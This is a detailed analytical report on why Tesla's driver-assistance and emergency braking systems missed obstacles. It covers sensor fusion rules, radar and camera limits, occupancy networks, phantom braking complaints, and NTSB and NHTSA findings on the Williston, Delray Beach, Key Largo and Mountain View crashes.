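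Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that systems like this go wrong when they meet something like an overturned double trailer without having trained on pictures of one. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Autopilot Still Sucks Because Elon Only Wants To Use Cameras* quotes him as saying "it just didn't know what it was". A person would have realised that something big was in the road. An overturned truck is a strong candidate for this failure to label an object. But Koopman was describing how such systems tend to fail, and the video doesn't show the classifier's output, so it can't confirm that this happened here.

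Tesla said that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and that it began braking before the impact. If the car did brake, the software more likely recognised the truck late than failed to recognise it at all.

The video draws on the newspaper's wider analysis of Tesla crashes. Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes to NHTSA since 2021, with many details hidden from the public. The newspaper matched these reports with reports from individual states and reconstructed 222 of the crashes. In 44, a Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly, and in 31 it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop caused the most serious injuries and deaths. These numbers don't show what share of Autopilot crashes were of this type, because the newspaper could include only the crashes it matched.

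The most direct evidence of what the cameras registered is raw data, supplied by an anonymous hacker, from a different crash near Los Angeles in 2021. As a crashed pickup truck came into view, one of the Tesla's cameras registered it and another did not. As the car got closer, it failed to recognise the truck and hit it at full speed.

John Bernal, who used to label images for Tesla, offered a possible reason for such disagreements. He said the cameras were poorly calibrated, so an object placed correctly in one camera could be six feet too near or too far in another, or five feet in the air. Tesla dismissed Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, and his remarks were not about the car in this crash. If he is right, extra cameras give the software more chances to detect an obstacle but also conflicting positions that it must reconcile.

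### Braking for occupied space

Tesla later developed a method that can detect an obstacle without identifying it. Ashok Elluswamy, who led its Autopilot software, presented the method in 2022 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The software divides the space around the car into small cells, or voxels. An "occupancy network" uses video from several cameras to estimate the probability that each voxel is occupied and how its contents will move. Tesmanian's *Tesla Solves for General Obstacle Detection by Use of Occupancy Networks* explains that the aim is to avoid objects the car cannot identify. According to 42HOW (2022), the network produces only approximate shapes because the car has limited computing power and memory, but these are enough for most purposes.

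A car that brakes for any occupied space can stop for an overturned truck even if its software has no label for one. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) lists overturned vehicles and fallen rubble among the hazards that this approach should handle and a fixed list of classes does not. The network still has to learn from data how to infer from images which space is occupied, so an unfamiliar or badly lit object could look like empty road or appear at the wrong distance.

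*DSOcc* (2025), a study of similar networks, found that one camera-based model classified nearly 40 per cent of occupied voxels as unoccupied. The model did not necessarily miss 40 per cent of obstacles, because a truck fills many voxels and the car would still have reason to brake if some of them were missing. A small or distant object fills fewer voxels, so the model is more likely to miss it entirely.

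Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that networks that predict which space is occupied and also label what occupies it tend to assign unknown objects to known classes. In one real street scene, a box on the road was labeled a motorcycle. That mistake is fairly harmless for braking, because the car should avoid a motorcycle too. Predicting that the space is empty would be worse.

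Zhang and colleagues added a check that scores how unusual each voxel is. On real anomalies, it ranked an anomalous voxel above an ordinary one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The check gives the lowest possible score to voxels that the network predicts to be empty, so it cannot detect an object that the network has missed entirely. *Dr.Occ* (2026) describes the problem of rare classes in this field as largely unaddressed.

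Predicting occupied space also depends on good images. *M^2-Occ* (2026) shows that existing models fail when one camera view, such as the front one, is missing. Glare can similarly obscure part of a view, and NHTSA has been examining how Tesla's cars detect when glare has degraded their cameras' images.

The most encouraging results come from changing the training data. In *TriO*, Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026) argue that a finite list of classes leaves out the rare events that matter most for safety. Their method, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, instead uses estimates of depth and surface angle to label anything that rises above the road. On recordings of unexpected objects on roads, labels made from camera images alone captured 76.3 per cent of the obstacle points, and adding lidar raised this to 79.9 per cent. Methods that search an image for objects described in words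 captured less than 60 per cent, even when the researchers supplied the object's name.

The geometric approach therefore does better on the objects that a vehicle classifier handles worst. But the complete model, trained on the combined labels, still missed 29 per cent of the obstacles by the same measure, even though it used lidar as well as cameras. None of these studies tested Tesla's own network, so they don't show how well a Tesla would now respond to an overturned truck at night.

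## The rule that both sensors must agree before braking

The camera and the radar sense the road separately, and the car's software has to combine their outputs before it can act, a step engineers call fusion. NHTSA wrote in its report on the Williston crash that the emergency braking system on first-generation Teslas "requires agreement from both sensor systems to initiate automatic braking".

According to the NTSB, when Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but couldn't classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected the object too. The car therefore still needed a radar detection to brake for a sideways trailer or overturned truck that the camera detected but couldn't classify.

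### What each rule does when the sensors disagree

The obvious alternative is to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle. The table compares the two rules.

| Camera reports an obstacle | Radar reports an obstacle | Agreement rule | Either-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | No | Does not brake | Brakes |
| No | Yes | Does not brake | Brakes |
| No | No | Does not brake | Does not brake |

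Under the agreement rule, the car doesn't brake for a truck standing in its lane if the camera has identified the truck correctly but the radar software has discarded its echo. The same rule prevents an unnecessary emergency stop when only the radar reports an object and that object is a bridge.

Under the agreement rule, then, a single miss is enough to prevent braking. Adding a radar to a car that already brakes on the camera's report can only reduce the number of times it brakes, for real obstacles as well as imaginary ones. Each sensor protects against the other's false alarms, and neither covers for the other's misses. Tesla called the radar's wavelength "redundant", which most people would take to mean that one sensor could stand in for the other. For emergency braking under this rule, it couldn't. (How often each row of the table occurs depends on how far the two sensors' misses coincide.)

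The table also leaves out timing. Under the agreement rule, the car has to wait for the slower sensor, while under the either-sensor rule it acts on the faster one. If the radar detects a stopped truck at 120 metres and the camera only at 40, a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking 2.4 seconds later under the agreement rule. Braking hard from 120 metres, the car would stop well short of the truck, but from 40 metres it would still hit the truck at about 48 mph.

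The car may also fail to brake when both sensors detect the truck, because the software must first match the two detections to the same object, usually by comparing direction, distance and speed. If the radar places a truck 80 metres away and the camera places it at 150, the software may treat them as two objects, each detected by only one sensor. Tesla has not published how closely the detections had to match, so it's impossible to say whether a failed match contributed to any of the crashes.

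### Why designers accept missed obstacles

Carmakers did not have to require both sensors to agree. According to NHTSA, a research project it sponsored had by 2011 validated radar-only, camera-only and combined systems for avoiding rear-end collisions or making them less severe. The case for requiring agreement is that cars encounter bridges and signs far more often than stopped trucks in their lane.

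Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car passes 1,000 harmless structures for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and the radar software mistakes 1 per cent of the structures for obstacles. A car that braked on the radar alone would make ten false stops for each real one. If the camera wrongly confirms one of those ten, the agreement rule cuts the false stops to one. However, the camera can now prevent a necessary stop. If it misses three in ten stopped vehicles, the car will fail to brake for at least those three, however good the radar is.

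A false stop at highway speed is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from 74 mph in about four seconds. If the following car can brake equally hard, it avoids a collision only when the time gap between the cars is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. A driver who is one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front.

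Worry about false braking also limited what emergency braking was designed to do. The 2011 project also tested systems on crossing traffic, and none responded reliably. Its report, which NHTSA quotes, gave several reasons not to expect braking for crossing traffic soon, including the difficulty of adding it without also adding "undesirable false activation".

Responsibility matters too, although it isn't put this way in the documents. Missing a truck seems less serious than stopping for no reason, because the driver of a Level 2 car is there to brake for the truck, whereas the car alone causes the false stop. This reasoning is sound when the driver is watching the road. In the crashes that the NTSB investigated, the drivers were not, so a miss was more serious than the reasoning assumes.

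Cautious emergency braking is still worth having because it can prevent many ordinary collisions, even if it does not brake for a trailer lying across the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimated that systems meeting the industry's 2016 commitment would cut rear-end crashes by 40 per cent.

### No target means a clear road

The cruise control, which should slow the car well before emergency braking is needed, has its own way of failing.

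According to NHTSA, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the driver's set speed when it detects no vehicle ahead in the lane. The published descriptions include no intermediate state for a possible obstacle. If the software fails to accept a truck as a target, the system holds the set speed as it would on an empty road.

If the car is already at its set speed, it maintains that speed. If a slower vehicle has been holding it back and then changes lanes, the cruise control accelerates to the set speed, even if a stopped truck is now directly ahead. The Culver City car was accelerating in this way when its late warning sounded.

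It would be hard to run a cruise control that slowed the car whenever it was unsure, because it would slow for every gantry. But not slowing when unsure has a serious drawback, because cruise control is more useful than emergency braking. In NHTSA's track tests, cruise control generally avoided a rear-end collision without any help from emergency braking.

The cruise control also needs more room to stop. The NTSB gives its maximum deceleration as 0.5 g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. From 74 mph, a car braking at that rate needs about 112 metres to stop, compared with 68 metres for hard braking. If the software accepts a stopped truck as a target at 90 metres, the cruise control can no longer stop in time, and emergency braking or the driver has to provide the extra braking. Tesla had a separate alert, the Brake Capacity Warning, which sounded when the car was closing on a vehicle too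 fast for the cruise control's braking. Like the braking, the warning worked only if the car had detected the vehicle.

The two systems don't give two independent chances to brake for an object, because both use the same camera and radar. If neither sensor reports the object, both systems miss it. Whether the cruise control also required the sensors to agree isn't documented.

### Letting the radar brake alone

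Four months after the Williston crash, Tesla announced that it would relax the rule. In a post of September 11, 2016, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, the company wrote that radar could become a primary sensor "without requiring the camera to confirm visual image recognition". Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explaining on a press call why the company had not done this earlier: "We weren't confident that we could resolve false positives".

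The plan was to reduce false positives in three stages. New software gave the car access to six times as many radar objects from the same hardware, with more information about each. The car would then compare successive radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, with its own speed and expected path to distinguish real objects from stray reflections.

Tesla considered bridges and overhead signs much harder. Where a road dips under a bridge, the bridge appears to lie straight ahead, and neither map data nor GPS height is accurate enough to show that the car will pass beneath it. Tesla's solution was to use its customers' cars to map the harmless objects. At first the cars would only record the positions of stationary radar objects, when they would have braked, and what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "whitelist" of places where radar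 returns were considered harmless.

With this method, the radar doesn't need to distinguish a bridge from a truck, because the bridge was there when earlier cars passed and the truck was not. But a truck that breaks down under a listed bridge returns an echo from almost the same place as the bridge. Unless the list is precise about distance and the radar can separate the two echoes, the software may ignore both. A newly built sign may also cause needless braking until enough cars have passed it.

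Tesla would take the final step only once the data showed that false braking would be rare. A car would then begin to brake mildly on radar alone, increasing to full force when the system was about 99.99 per cent certain of a collision. Tesla said this would cut the impact speed enough to make serious injuries unlikely. The reduction depends largely on how quickly the braking strengthens. A car travelling at 74 mph that brakes at a mild 2 metres per second squared over the last 100 metres still hits the obstacle at 59 mph.

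Taken literally, and ignoring the milder braking that comes first, requiring 99.99 per cent certainty before emergency braking means accepting 9,999 missed collisions to avoid one false emergency stop. That ratio would be hard to defend for a car without a driver. It makes more sense if the designers expected the driver to deal with nearly all the misses.

The announcement also promised better handling of cut-outs. The radar would bounce its signal under the vehicle in front and track the one ahead of it, so the car could brake for something its camera couldn't see.

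It is unclear how much of this Tesla put into its cars, and when. Musk said that Tesla believed the update would have saved Joshua Brown, the driver killed at Williston. But the Culver City crash happened in January 2018, 16 months after the announcement, and Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking on that car needed both sensors to agree. Radar-only braking may have applied only to the cruise control, or it may not have been active on that car. In March 2019 a newer Tesla hit a crossing trailer at Delray Beach without braking. Its hardware was different from that of Brown's car, so the crash doesn't refute Musk's claim, but if Tesla had solved the problem in 2016, the solution did not carry over to the newer car.

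### Dropping the radar

In 2021 Tesla took the opposite approach, announcing that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar, starting with May deliveries, as Electrek reported. Musk had argued in April that vision is more precise than radar when they disagree, and that improving the cameras was therefore better than fusing data from both sensors.

The rating bodies reacted at once. According to Krisher (2021), NHTSA removed the marks on its website that credited the two models with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after April 27, and IIHS planned to remove its top safety award. They acted because the equipment had changed, so their decisions are not evidence that the new cars braked worse.

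Removing the radar from a system that strictly requires both sensors to agree should not, in principle, make the car miss more obstacles. Under that rule, the car braked only for objects the camera had detected. Without the radar, it can also brake for objects that the camera detects but whose echoes the radar software used to discard. However, the radar can no longer prevent braking for the camera's false alarms. This comparison assumes that the camera can replace the radar's measurements of distance and speed, which is difficult in fog or at long range. It also assumes that the car was not already braking on radar alone, since removing the radar would end any such braking.

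Complaints about false braking did follow. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022, it had received 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). By May 4, when it wrote to Tesla asking for data, it had received 758 (NHTSA, 2022).

NHTSA (2026) closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. Most of the reports came from Tesla's own records. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many said this happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

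The shadows are the best clue to the cause. A shadow can look like an object to a camera, but it returns no radar echo, so a car that required both sensors to agree should not have braked for it. NHTSA wrote only that Tesla's data showed some behaviour that "aligned with" the change from radar and vision to vision alone. It also noted that complaints rose around the time of a recall, news coverage and the opening of its own inquiry. It attributed the problem to the cruise control and Autopilot, which it treated as separate from emergency braking. The agreement rule is documented only for emergency braking, so the complaints can't reliably show what happens when a carmaker abandons it.

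In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, though owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had grown used to.

NHTSA identified no collisions in these reports and judged the hazard to drivers to be low. This weakens the argument that avoiding false braking should take priority over almost everything else, at least for braking of this strength. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, less than half that of an emergency stop, and drivers usually cancelled it by pressing the accelerator. A full emergency stop for a shadow would be far more dangerous. The sensible compromise may be close to what Tesla outlined in 2016, in which detection by one sensor is enough for mild braking but full braking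 requires stronger evidence.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two people died in October 2025 in crashes in which a car had stopped completely in traffic. The role of driver assistance became public only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a semi-truck clipped the car and pushed it into a second semi-truck. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Florida troopers could not explain why the car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*.

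On October 31, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla's report listed the car as stopped in clear weather, with driver assistance "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

The reasons for both stops are undisclosed. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. "Verified Engaged" doesn't establish that the system stopped the car, because the reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

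False braking is one possible explanation, but it doesn't fit well with NHTSA's inquiry, in which the cars slowed without stopping completely. Both cars were also built before Tesla dropped the radar, although their model year doesn't show whether their software still used it.

Another possibility is that the drivers had stopped responding. Autopilot on the Williston car was designed to slow to a stop in its lane, with the hazard lights flashing, if the driver ignored a series of warnings to hold the wheel. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, objected to this in a statement attached to the Williston report. He warned that a car standing still among fast traffic is much more likely to be in a serious crash, and asked whether stopping was any better than letting the car drive on. No public evidence shows that this happened in Florida or Arizona, and a driver could also have stopped the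 car deliberately or because of an emergency.

### Key Largo and the driver's foot

A car that detects an obstacle may still not brake for it, because the driver can override the cruise control with the accelerator. Drivers can use the override to cancel false braking, as the owners who complained of it did, but it can also prevent necessary braking. According to the NTSB, when Autopilot limited the Williston car's cruising speed to 45 mph, the driver could go faster by pressing the pedal, and the car slowed again once the driver let go.

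This became the central dispute over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot, with his foot on the accelerator, when he reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

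At the 2025 trial in Miami, the plaintiffs used data recovered from the car's computer to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle but failed to warn McGee or brake. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and was solely to blame. In August the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026.

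If the plaintiffs were right about the data, the car already had the information it needed, so better sensors alone would not have prevented this crash. The verdict doesn't settle whether the car would have braked if McGee had lifted his foot off the accelerator. But a warning would not have required taking control from him, and he needed one because he was searching the floor for a phone.

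## Trailers crossing the road at Williston and Delray Beach

NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reconstructs the crash near Williston, in which Joshua Brown's Model S ran under a trailer. According to the car's data, in the last ten seconds Brown touched neither the accelerator nor the brake, the steering wheel stayed within one degree of straight ahead, and the speed fell only from 74.1 to 73.9 mph. The car's failure to brake therefore can't be attributed to an override like the one in dispute at Key Largo.

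### The final seconds at Williston

The crash happened at 4:36 p.m. on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a grass median and a speed limit of 65 mph. Brown was heading east in the right-hand lane. A truck with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer was coming the other way and turned left across the eastbound lanes to reach a side road. The car's hood went under the trailer, and its windshield and roof hit the trailer's side. The car came out on the other side going only about 10 mph slower.

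The road slopes down to the intersection from a low crest. NTSB investigators calculated from the road's profile that the two drivers could have seen each other from 345 metres away, or up to 10.4 seconds before the impact. NHTSA's team measured the driver's view using a similar truck and car, and Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reported that the top of the truck came into view at 432 metres and all of it at 293 metres. NHTSA estimated more cautiously that Brown had at least seven seconds to act.

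The truck was in the car's lane for much less time than that. The truck driver said in a second interview that he had stopped in the median first. If he did, NHTSA estimated in its reconstruction that he set off at least 6.3 seconds before the impact. The Tesla hit the trailer about 14 metres behind the front of the truck. At 10 to 15 mph, a truck takes two to three seconds to travel that far, so the car's lane was clear until two to three seconds before the impact. The car covered roughly 70 to 100 metres in those last seconds. Hard braking would have stopped it in 68 metres, but the cruise control's gentler braking would have needed 112.

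An attentive driver can see the truck start to turn and predict where it is going. If Brown had reacted 1.5 seconds after the truck set off and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, less than a third of the deceleration in an emergency stop, the trailer would have cleared the lane before he arrived. A system that responds only to vehicles in its own lane has just the last two or three seconds to detect the trailer and brake.

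The car's log shows no vehicle ahead for the final 95 seconds, and the NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. NHTSA's reconstruction puts the car's line of detection at about 205 metres, or 6.2 seconds of driving, so the truck was within that distance for almost its entire turn. It is therefore unlikely that the software accepted the truck as a target and then failed to brake. The radar may still have received an echo, because an echo that the software discarded would not necessarily appear in the data Tesla supplied.

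Brown had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven warnings to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them. The NTSB could not establish why he was inattentive. NHTSA's investigators could not confirm allegations that he was watching a film. They found a laptop and a mount that would have held it within his reach, but no portable DVD player or discs.

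### One explanation for each sensor

According to NHTSA, the camera software was trained on images of the backs of vehicles, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree, so either limitation alone would have been enough to prevent braking for a crossing trailer.

This explanation would still account for the car's failure to brake if half of it were wrong, which also makes it hard to test. NHTSA based it on the design of the system and had no recordings of what each sensor detected that afternoon.

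The radar explanation is also incomplete, because the trailer's direction of travel doesn't fully account for the car's failure to treat it as an obstacle standing in the road. A trailer crossing straight ahead has almost the same Doppler shift as a fixed object, and according to NHTSA's report, Tesla's system was meant to avoid stationary objects in the car's path when the cruise control was on. The camera may have failed to confirm the trailer. Brown's car, which was running software from April 2016, may also not have had the feature yet, since NHTSA gives no exact date for the update that added it.

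In a statement on June 30, 2016, which Traffic Technology Today reproduced, Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". The passage named no sensor, but DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) took it to mean the camera, which is the natural reading because radar does not respond to colour or daylight. Elon Musk said separately on Twitter, as Good Morning America reported, that the radar tunes out things such as overhead road signs to avoid false braking.

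Musk's explanation of the radar is compatible with NHTSA's. To a radar that can't measure height, a large, flat surface that isn't itself moving toward or away from the car resembles a road sign. Musk's remark goes further by suggesting that the radar received an echo from the trailer and the software discarded it.

Tesla's and NHTSA's explanations of the camera's failure are harder to reconcile. Tesla attributed it to the light, in which case the same car might have recognised the same trailer under a darker sky. NHTSA attributed it to the images the software had learned from, which would mean the weather made little difference.

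### Was the trailer lost against the sky?

The sun was behind the Tesla, so it was not shining into the camera. At the time of the crash it stood about 45 degrees above the horizon and almost due west, and the car was heading roughly east. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, the sun lit up the objects in front of the car. A witness driving behind the truck told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem. He was heading west, towards the sun, so he was more likely to be dazzled than Brown was, although he could speak only for himself.

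This is good evidence against glare from sunlight entering the lens, but Tesla's statement was about contrast. A white panel in full sun can be about as bright as the sky behind it, and software may then have difficulty detecting the edge between them. The sun was shining on the side of the trailer facing the car, which makes poor contrast more plausible.

The slope of the road makes it less plausible that the camera could not distinguish the trailer from the sky. The car was descending a gradient of about 2.15 per cent. When it was 80 metres from the trailer, a camera mounted 1.3 metres above the road would have been about 3 metres above the road surface at the intersection. The side of the trailer began about 1 metre above the road and, if it was the usual American height, ended at about 4.1 metres. Roughly the lower two-thirds was therefore below the camera's eye level, with the ground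 behind it rather than the sky. At 150 metres, the whole trailer would have been below eye level.

This calculation is approximate because the slope is not perfectly even. But it suggests that only the upper part of the trailer could have blended into the sky during the seconds when braking might have helped. The lower edge, the wheels and the gap underneath should still have been visible. Poor contrast may have made the trailer harder to recognise, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Investigators recovered no images of the crash that could confirm this or rule it out.

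### Track tests with crossing vehicles

Engineers knew well before the Williston crash that braking systems had difficulty with crossing vehicles. The federally sponsored braking project that began in 2007 developed tests for several types of collision. Two of these types resemble the Williston crash: a vehicle driving straight across the car's path, and an oncoming vehicle turning left across it. The project's 2011 report listed the tests for both as "not validated" because none of the systems responded to them reliably, whatever their configuration or settings.

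Besides the risk of false braking, the report cited a lack of time as a cause. In the straight-crossing test, the target was in the sensors' field of view so briefly that the system "usually recognized [it] very late or not at all". This applies only partly to Williston, where the truck approached from ahead and was probably in the camera's view for several seconds, but was in the car's lane for only two or three.

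Shortly after the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to an artificial crossing vehicle. It tested each car under manual driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and lane centring on.

These results weaken Tesla's bright-sky explanation, because the cars failed without a white trailer in front of them. The Mercedes result also shows that the weakness was not unique to Tesla. But NHTSA did not test a real trailer, and it did not report what either sensor had detected, so the tests don't show which step failed.

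### A second trailer at Delray Beach

At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a 2018 Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. A truck leaving a farm's driveway slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and began crossing the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind the trailer's midpoint. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed its 50-year-old driver, and the car coasted another 510 metres.

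The driver had been on Autopilot for only about ten seconds, according to Claims Journal (2019). For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel. Tesla told the NTSB that this was too short to trigger a warning, according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*. Brown had ignored the road for much of a long trip, whereas this driver seems to have stopped steering almost as soon as Autopilot was on.

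If the truck was about as long as the one at Williston, it probably blocked the car's lane for slightly less than three seconds. At 69 mph, the car would have covered about 85 metres in that time, and it needed about 60 metres to stop under hard braking. Prompt emergency braking could have prevented the crash, with somewhat more room to spare than at Williston.

The light was different at Delray Beach. Sunrise was at about 6:45 that day, and the crash happened nearly half an hour earlier, so there was no brightly lit sky for the trailer to blend into. Darkness can also reduce contrast, but the NTSB's brief in the AI Incident Database says that video from the car's forward camera shows the truck crossing the highway ahead. The brief adds that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. People could recognise the truck in the camera's images, so the failure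 must have come later, in the software.

After the 2016 crash, Tesla emphasised the conditions that afternoon, but by 2020 it was describing a permanent limit of the system. It told the NTSB that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on the Model 3 were not designed to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) adds that, by Tesla's analysis, Autopilot did not treat the truck as a "threat" because the company had designed it for highways without crossing traffic.

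The table compares the main explanations with what is known about each crash.

| Explanation | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| White trailer lost against a bright sky | Possible for the upper part of the trailer | Ruled out; the sun had not risen |
| Camera software trained on the backs of vehicles | Documented by NHTSA | Unknown; the car was of a later generation |
| Radar software discarded an object with almost no radial speed | Likely | Likely |
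| Emergency braking not designed for crossing traffic | Documented by NHTSA | Documented by Tesla |

Delray Beach is strong evidence that this kind of crash does not require a bright sky. It also makes a fault in one particular camera or chip a less likely explanation, because the later generation of hardware had three forward cameras instead of one. In both crashes, however, a long vehicle crossed the road at low speed, the car depended on a single forward radar, and the designers had not intended emergency braking to respond to it.

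If the software was never meant to brake for crossing traffic, the car might have failed to brake even if both sensors had detected the trailer perfectly. Because the two crashes differ in so many ways, they can't show whether the system failed to detect the truck or detected it and did not respond. Another Tesla hit a crossing trailer near Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023.

### No defect, but the wrong road

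NHTSA and the NTSB agreed that the Williston car could not be expected to brake for a crossing truck, but they drew different conclusions from this.

NHTSA identified no defect in the car because competitors' emergency braking had the same limit. It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety-related defect.

The comparison works well for emergency braking, a backup that people hardly notice until it acts, but less well for Autopilot, which does enough of the driving that people stop watching the road. NHTSA considered this risk, writing that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers and that distractions of more than seven seconds were uncommon "but foreseeable". It concluded that Tesla had dealt with the risk adequately. Brown's trip is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because the car warned him seven times and he still had his hands on the wheel for only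 about 1 per cent of his time on Autopilot. Tesla did tighten the warnings in September 2016, so that a driver who repeatedly ignored them lost the use of Autosteer.

NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. This figure covers all the miles the cars drove after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it can't show how safe the system was in use. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) disputed the reported fall.

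The NTSB started from the same limitation and asked why Autopilot was available on US 27A, where vehicles can cross at intersections and driveways. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. But the car's software classed US 27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Christopher Hart, the NTSB member who objected to cars stopping in their lane, pointed out that the manual's wording was ambiguous, since US 27A is arguably a highway.

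The car already had much of the information it needed to enforce the limit, because it used GPS, map data and speed signs to identify the type of road and adjusted its maximum speed accordingly. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent driver-assistance systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla changed how the type of road affected the timing of its warnings, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The stretch of highway at Delray Beach had about 34 intersections and private driveways in five miles.

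The NTSB has the better argument on this point. Its recommendation doesn't depend on knowing whether the camera or the radar was at fault, because Tesla accepted that the system was not designed for crossing traffic. A warning in the manual relies on the driver to remember that limit on a road where the car otherwise seems to drive well. NHTSA's position later moved some way toward the NTSB's. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a recall that Tesla filed in December 2023, after discussions with the agency, for all its models with any version of Autopilot. Tesla had concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

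The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio, so that a car would not have to rely on its own sensors to detect a crossing truck. A simulation study that the NTSB cites estimated that such a system could prevent 19 to 35 per cent of crashes in which one vehicle drives straight across another's path at an intersection. Both vehicles would need the equipment, but the rule NHTSA proposed in 2017 left out heavy trucks.

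Autopilot would have been unavailable at both Williston and Delray Beach if Tesla had blocked it on roads with crossing traffic. That restriction would not have affected the crashes at Mountain View and Culver City, which happened on freeways, the kind of road Tesla had designed the system for.

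## The highway barrier at Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, Autopilot steered a 2017 Tesla Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, and the car hit a highway barrier.

### A left exit with a history of crashes

US Highway 101 has six southbound lanes at this point. The two leftmost are carpool lanes. The far left lane exits to State Route 85, and the one beside it stays on US-101. Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer on his way to work, was in the lane that stays on US-101. Between the two carpool lanes is a gore, the wedge of pavement where lanes split, with a white line eight inches wide along each side and a concrete barrier at the far end.

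A crash attenuator stood in front of the concrete. Its front end slides backward when a car hits it, and a hydraulic cylinder resists the movement, so the car stops less abruptly. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) reports that a Toyota Prius hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph 11 days before Huang's crash. The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. The crash left the attenuator fully collapsed.

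The California Highway Patrol responded to that crash but didn't report the damage to Caltrans, the state transportation department. Caltrans workers found it on March 20 and put out cones and a barricade. Their supervisor had no spare attenuator and too few staff, and Caltrans didn't replace the damaged one until March 26, three days after Huang died. The NTSB found that Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working, according to The Almanac.

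Vehicles had hit this attenuator at least five times in the three years before the crash, once fatally, and another hit it two months afterwards. Caltrans had repaired it more than twice as often as any other left-exit attenuator in the district. Evidently, vehicles also drove into this gore without Autopilot engaged.

### The last eight seconds

Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but a slower vehicle ahead was holding the car to about 64 mph. The table combines the recorded data in *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022), a set of NTSB slides, with the lane-tracking details in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020).

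| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 64.3 mph | 748 ft (228 m) | The car is following a vehicle 84 ft (26 m) ahead |
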